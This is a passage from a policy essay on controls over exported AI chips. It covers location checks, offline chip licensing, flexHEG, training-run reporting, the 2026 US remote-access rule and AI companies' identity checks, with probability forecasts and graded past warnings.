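*The next step is a legal duty to verify the location of exported data-centre chips, which would extend step 4 from neoclouds to nearly every foreign buyer.* The chance that such an American rule is in force by the end of 2028 is about 70%. This assumes an 85% chance that the measure becomes law in this defence bill and, if it does, an 80% chance that Commerce has a rule in force a year after its deadline. Together these give 68%, and the small remainder allows for Commerce acting without the new law. Four of the nine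 step 4 warnings were at least partly true, and that record alone would suggest a chance nearer to half. The higher figure is reasonable because the text is almost through Congress and the main company affected has stopped fighting it.

Companies could satisfy the rule with inspections or certified inventories, but pings will probably become the usual method. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the committee's version, allows for ten more staff at the Commerce Department and $12 million up to 2031. The staff would write rules, handle licences and prepare reports, and the estimate includes no new team of inspectors. With that budget, the department will prefer evidence it receives automatically.

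*The step after that is a new function on exported chips, either a check on what they compute or a way to limit or disable them.* There is about a 20% chance that the United States will require either by the end of 2031, and perhaps a 5% chance that it will require remote disabling by then. If the June text became law this month, Commerce's study would come in December 2028 and any requirement based on it up to two years later, at least a year before the end of 2031.

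Laplace's rule, applied to the one success among the eleven earlier warnings about new purposes, gives 15%. The estimate rises a little because pings can't address Scott's complaint about remote use, and each failed ping will be an argument for stronger measures. At the hearing, Scott also asked whether chip companies could be trusted without "perpetual oversight", which suggests he wants more than a single check. However, the sponsors removed both functions from the bill within ten weeks, and allied governments would object much more strongly to a kill switch than to a ping.

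Washington is more likely to control what foreigners do with the chips through chip licences and cloud access rules, which need no new function in the hardware. Nvidia has already promised to apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access worldwide.

### Scores

None of the warnings about AI chips can be graded yet. Reber described what would follow *if* governments demanded kill switches, the Chinese regulator made a claim about existing chips, and the industry association wrote only that tracking was "potentially" infeasible. The assurances are more definite. In December 2025 Nvidia described its software as opt-in. Because that description was in the present tense, the table lists it as an assurance that the software would stay opt-in. It handles Safford's statements about the TPM the same way.

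| Type | Source | Claim | Made | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Nvidia | Its chips have no kill switch | August 2025 | Came true so far |
| Assurance | Nvidia | The monitoring software is opt-in | December 2025 | Partly true: compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States |
| Assurance | Sponsors of the Chip Security Act | The law does not oblige Commerce to require a kill switch | July 2025 | Not yet due: Congress has not passed it |

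## Licences and access rules for running AI models

Some controls go beyond checking a chip's location and determine whether it runs, what it may compute or who may use it remotely. Researchers have designed chips that stop without a renewed licence and chips that report large training runs, though no government requires either. An American rule on renting chips to foreign companies is already in force, and AI companies check the identity of some customers.

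### Chips that stop when a licence runs out

Two reports of early 2024, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and from RAND, a policy research institute, described "offline licensing". Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out the simplest version:

1. A regulator signs a small file that names one chip and grants it a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work.
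2. The owner loads the file. The chip checks the signature and records the file's number, so that nobody can use it twice.
3. The chip counts down its allowance as it works.
4. At zero, it stops until it receives another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, about a week's work at 1.7 billion cycles a second. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which a chip with an expired licence might keep running at reduced capacity instead of stopping. The chip needs no internet connection, and a smuggler gains nothing by keeping it offline. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues call expiry the only reliable remote off switch, because an owner can block any stop signal sent to a chip.

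Petrie wanted to make smuggled chips useless and to let regulators halt dangerous training. Chip makers might also gain if licences let them sell to customers whom export rules now exclude. Nvidia's H100 appears to have the necessary security features already, so a firmware update might be enough to add the meter. The chip's signature check would then keep the owner from removing it.

The later risk is that a regulator withholds renewals for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Petrie writes that an application could ask what the chips are for, that a further firmware update could add finer controls, and that regulators could hold back licences "more broadly" if one system turned out to be very dangerous. He suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence. This is meant to guard against theft of the signing key, but it would also make political misuse harder.

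The design is also limited by secure memory, since a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for recording used licences. If each licence uses up one bit and a chip has 100, weekly licences would use them all in about two years. Longer licences would make the bits last longer, but refusing a new licence would then take longer to have an effect.

### Chips that report what they train

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that governments check large training runs after the fact. Chips in data centres would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The owner would keep records showing how each run produced its weights, and inspectors would check those records against the snapshots. Tracking chip sales would stop anyone from hoarding chips outside the scheme. Personal devices would be exempt.

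Inspectors could check only a small sample of chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If every chip keeps its snapshots, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one that took part.

Shavit cites Apple's App Store and Nvidia's limits on cryptocurrency mining as precedents. The mining limits show how such a control can fail. In 2021 Nvidia made some gaming cards run at about half speed when they detected Ethereum mining. It said it wanted the cards to reach gamers, and it sold separate cards to miners. Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that lifted the limit on one model, and by May 2022 mining software had defeated the limit altogether.

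Proponents of chip controls often admire the same features that critics of lock-in complain about. In January 2024, CNAS (2024) pointed out that many multiplayer games already used the TPM against cheats, and wrote that governing chips did not require secret monitoring or "back doors". In a December primer, CNAS (2024) praised the security module in Apple's iPhones and MacBooks, which lets only legitimate operating systems run and helps block unauthorised apps. For an iPhone owner who wants another operating system, this restriction is step 4.

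The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned Petrie and colleagues to study. A tamper-proof case would hold the AI chip and a second processor, which would see all the data going in and out and issue signed receipts for the work done. Receipts from many chips could be combined to prove, for example, that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing anything else about the model.

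The second processor could also enforce rules, such as blocking training beyond a set size. To keep the rules current, it could require a firmware update every three months or so and block the chip if the update was missing. Petrie and colleagues admit that it could not judge intentions, such as whether someone using the chip to search software for security holes meant to repair or exploit them. Developers might also evade a size limit by splitting one system into several smaller models.

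### Who could change the rules

Petrie and colleagues write that a worldwide system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse". They propose several safeguards, most of which have some counterpart on PCs and phones.

| Proposed safeguard | Nearest earlier case | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner alone sets the chip's rules | Secure Boot's Custom Mode | Microsoft required it on Intel-type PCs in 2011 and made it optional in 2015 |
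| Anyone can inspect the design | EME, the web standard for protected video | The standard is open, but the modules that decrypt films are not |
| Several states must approve each change | Replacing Microsoft's key on a PC, which needs the PC maker's signature too | The rule held, and it also delayed security updates in 2026 |
| Some computing always remains allowed | The off switch in PC firmware | PCs already sold kept it, but makers could leave it out of later ones |
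| Law limits what the system may do | The EU's rule that its identity wallet is voluntary | Too early to tell |

The guaranteed minimum, which Petrie and colleagues liken to a "bill of rights", looks the most durable. It would be built into the chip, where nobody could easily force a change. Google, by contrast, can alter Android's route for unregistered apps from its own servers. But a mistake in the guaranteed minimum would be just as hard to change.

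The original flexHEG idea included a stronger protection, in which existing rules would limit what later rules could contain. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably not feasible, at least at first, because the chip would need an exact definition of things like a "kill switch". They add that whoever had the power to set rules might not choose to limit that power. The main remaining protection is that several states must agree to new rules, which protects each state from the others but does less for a chip's owner if the states all agree.

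EFF's Owner Override would not work here, because the check is meant to catch violations by the owner. Petrie and colleagues prefer chips that only report, which they say would give states no new coercive power. But reporting becomes coercive when a seller or government demands it, as neoclouds have found with Nvidia's monitoring software.

The researchers who propose these controls describe the later steps openly, although they can't make anyone take them. Petrie and colleagues include a section called "From Best Practice to Requirement", in which companies adopt the technology for security, governments require it in some foreign data centres, and an international body later extends it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends offline licensing and "fixed sets", which limit how many chips can work together, partly to prepare for more enforceable rules. Anderson,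 by contrast, had to infer where trusted computing was going from its makers' motives.

Petrie and colleagues expected the AI Diffusion Rule to be an early stage of this route and to create some of the demand. The security conditions this Biden-era export rule set for foreign data centres were due to start in 2026, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule the month after Petrie and colleagues wrote.

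### The American rule on rented chips

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't import an Nvidia chip could lawfully rent access to one in Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network fell outside export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

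On 19 November 2026, the rules changed to require a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to prevent the use of remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips.

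Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, or 330 of the later B200, going by Nvidia's published speeds. Meta used more than 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3 model. Linked data centres count together, and an operator who takes on such customers after buying the chips also needs a licence.

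| Date | Change | Direction | Lock-in step for renters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 and 2014 | BIS says that renting out computing power is outside export rules | – | None |
| October 2022 | Licences become necessary to ship the most powerful chips to China | Wider, but not for renting | None |
| January 2024 | Commerce proposes that American cloud companies check foreign customers' identities | Proposal only | 3, if adopted |
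| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule creates worldwide chip licences and controls on some model weights | Wider, but never enforced | None in practice |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Narrower | None |
| November 2026 | The remote access rule takes effect, and BIS formally repeals the Diffusion Rule | Wider for Chinese-owned renters | 3 for renters, 4 for data-centre owners |

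Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule requires data centres to find out who owns their customers, which achieves much of what a licence inside the chip would do, without adding a new function to any chip.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". Volokh expects a first step to serve as precedent in this way. The obvious next steps are more countries, a lower threshold, or limits on particular uses. The rule already adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and lets the Commerce Secretary add other countries after consulting colleagues. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, and American-owned companies in the five countries if exporters report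 the sales.

A fixed threshold also becomes stricter without any new decision, because it takes fewer chips of each new generation to reach it. A data centre that could freely rent out 700 H100s would fall under the same rule if it replaced them with 700 B200s.

Opponents had little chance to protest against the final text before it took effect. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce used a 2018 law to skip the usual advance notice and comment. Comments close on 19 January, two months after the rule took effect. By contrast, Google published its web attestation proposal months before any site could use it.

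However, governments sometimes reverse such rules. In September 2025 BIS extended restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates, then suspended the change six weeks later during a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the pause to 10 January 2027. The US could use the remote access rule in trade negotiations in the same way. There is perhaps a 60% chance that Commerce widens the rule by the end of 2028 and a 40% chance that it suspends or loosens a main part of the rule, and it could do both.

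### Identity checks for the strongest models

Companies that sell access to models can check customers directly. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with an individual's government identity document before using some of its advanced models through its API. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said that a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies.

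That August, unverified organisations could use GPT-5 but could not stream its answers or see summaries of its reasoning. Those summaries would help a competitor train a rival model, so the check probably protects OpenAI's business as well as the public. If so, the check reached step 5 within months. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies majority-owned from China or other countries it doesn't serve, more than a year before Commerce applied a similar ownership test to rented chips.

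An identity check can help distinguish a security engineer from a burglar when both ask a model the same question, which flexHEG can't do. OpenAI used this reasoning in February 2026 for a programme that gives verified security professionals fewer refusals.

Critics fear that the check will spread from the strongest models to ordinary ones, and that companies will hold a record of what each named person asked. Stallman's story describes a similar record, in which every book reports who reads it. The check could spread without bad intent, because a capability that only the strongest model has in one year is usually cheap and common a few years later. If the rule applies to any model with that capability, it will end up covering nearly everybody. Mozilla's anonymous tokens could show that a customer had passed a check without revealing the customer's name, but a company investigating an attack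 would want the name.

Customers can at least switch to a rival, which may require less of them, or download a model and run it themselves. People whose bank demanded an approved phone rarely had such alternatives.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, copy it or train its safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall it. Shavit noted that people can copy trained weights without detection, which is why his scheme monitors training. The Diffusion Rule's control on weights exempted published ones, and BIS has now removed it.

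Downloadable models give customers an alternative to restricted services, as the CD did in music. As long as good ones exist, a company that makes its checks too intrusive will lose customers. Because people can also use these models to avoid company checks, a government that wants to stop dangerous uses will look to the chips, the only remaining point of control.

In FlexHEG, Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign popular models as "safe". Most chips used for running models would then need no licence and would work only within the guaranteed minimum. The signatures would work like Secure Boot's list of approved software. Somebody who downloaded a signed model and retrained it on medical records would need a licence to run the new, unsigned version at any significant scale on such a chip. In 2003, Anderson warned of the same problem with modified Linux programs. He was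 wrong about PCs, largely because owners could add their own keys.

Petrie and colleagues do not want to control small machines, and think that trying would be largely futile. They would confine the most powerful models to approved chips by encrypting the weights so that no other hardware could run them. This is DRM for models, and it has the same weakness as other DRM, because one successful extraction is enough to put the model on the internet. States would have far more reason to protect the keys than film studios do, but rival states would also try harder to get them.

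### Does the earlier record apply?

The best reason to apply the record from PCs and phones to AI chips is that so few companies control what the hardware will run. Nvidia designs most of the chips and signs their firmware, much as Microsoft's keys determine what most PCs load. On PCs and phones, however, a lack of alternatives predicted whether security features became control mechanisms, while control by a single company did not. Buyers of the fastest chips have few alternatives. Chip licences, like location checks, are also meant from the outset to restrict the owner.

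However, the buyers are few and large, so they can bargain over terms, including who signs the licences. But this mainly protects the buyers themselves, and a university that rents a few hundred chips would get whatever terms they had accepted.

The record is also more informative about companies than about states. Only four of the 29 graded warnings concerned courts or governments using a device against its owner. One came partly true, one came about by another route and two did not come true. Four cases are too few to predict much. States can impose controls faster than companies. Commerce put its rule into force three days after announcing it, while banks needed years to find enough customers with suitable phones. But states also give up controls in trade talks, and officials abandoned the Diffusion Rule after about four months.

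The harm a licence scheme might prevent affects how much is lost by heeding a false warning of abuse, not how often such warnings prove right. Suppose a scheme has a 20% chance of leading to an abuse that does 1 unit of harm, and lowers the chance of a catastrophe that does 1,000 units of harm by 0.1 percentage points. The expected harm is 0.2 units and the expected benefit is 1, so the scheme is worth having even if the critics are right about the risk of abuse. If it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 0.01 points, the expected benefit falls to 0.1 and the scheme isn't worth having. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a scheme would lower that chance.

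High stakes also make the later steps more likely. An argument strong enough to justify the first licence can justify a stricter one after the next incident, and Petrie and colleagues expect that a serious incident might persuade states to act. Supporters of copy protection could never credibly claim an emergency.

The 5% chance that the United States will require remote disabling by the end of 2031 includes chip licences, since an expired licence disables a chip or slows it down. A legal duty to report large training runs from the chip is more likely, but the 20% estimate for any new function includes it.

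### Scores

Almost everything the designers wrote describes what chips could do, so it can't be graded. Two statements by BIS can be. In 2009 it gave the opinion that selling computing power fell outside export rules. That opinion is graded as an assurance, like Safford's present-tense statements, and is now partly true, because it held for nearly 18 years and still covers most customers. The exemption for recommender systems in the 2026 rule has held so far, though for less than three weeks.
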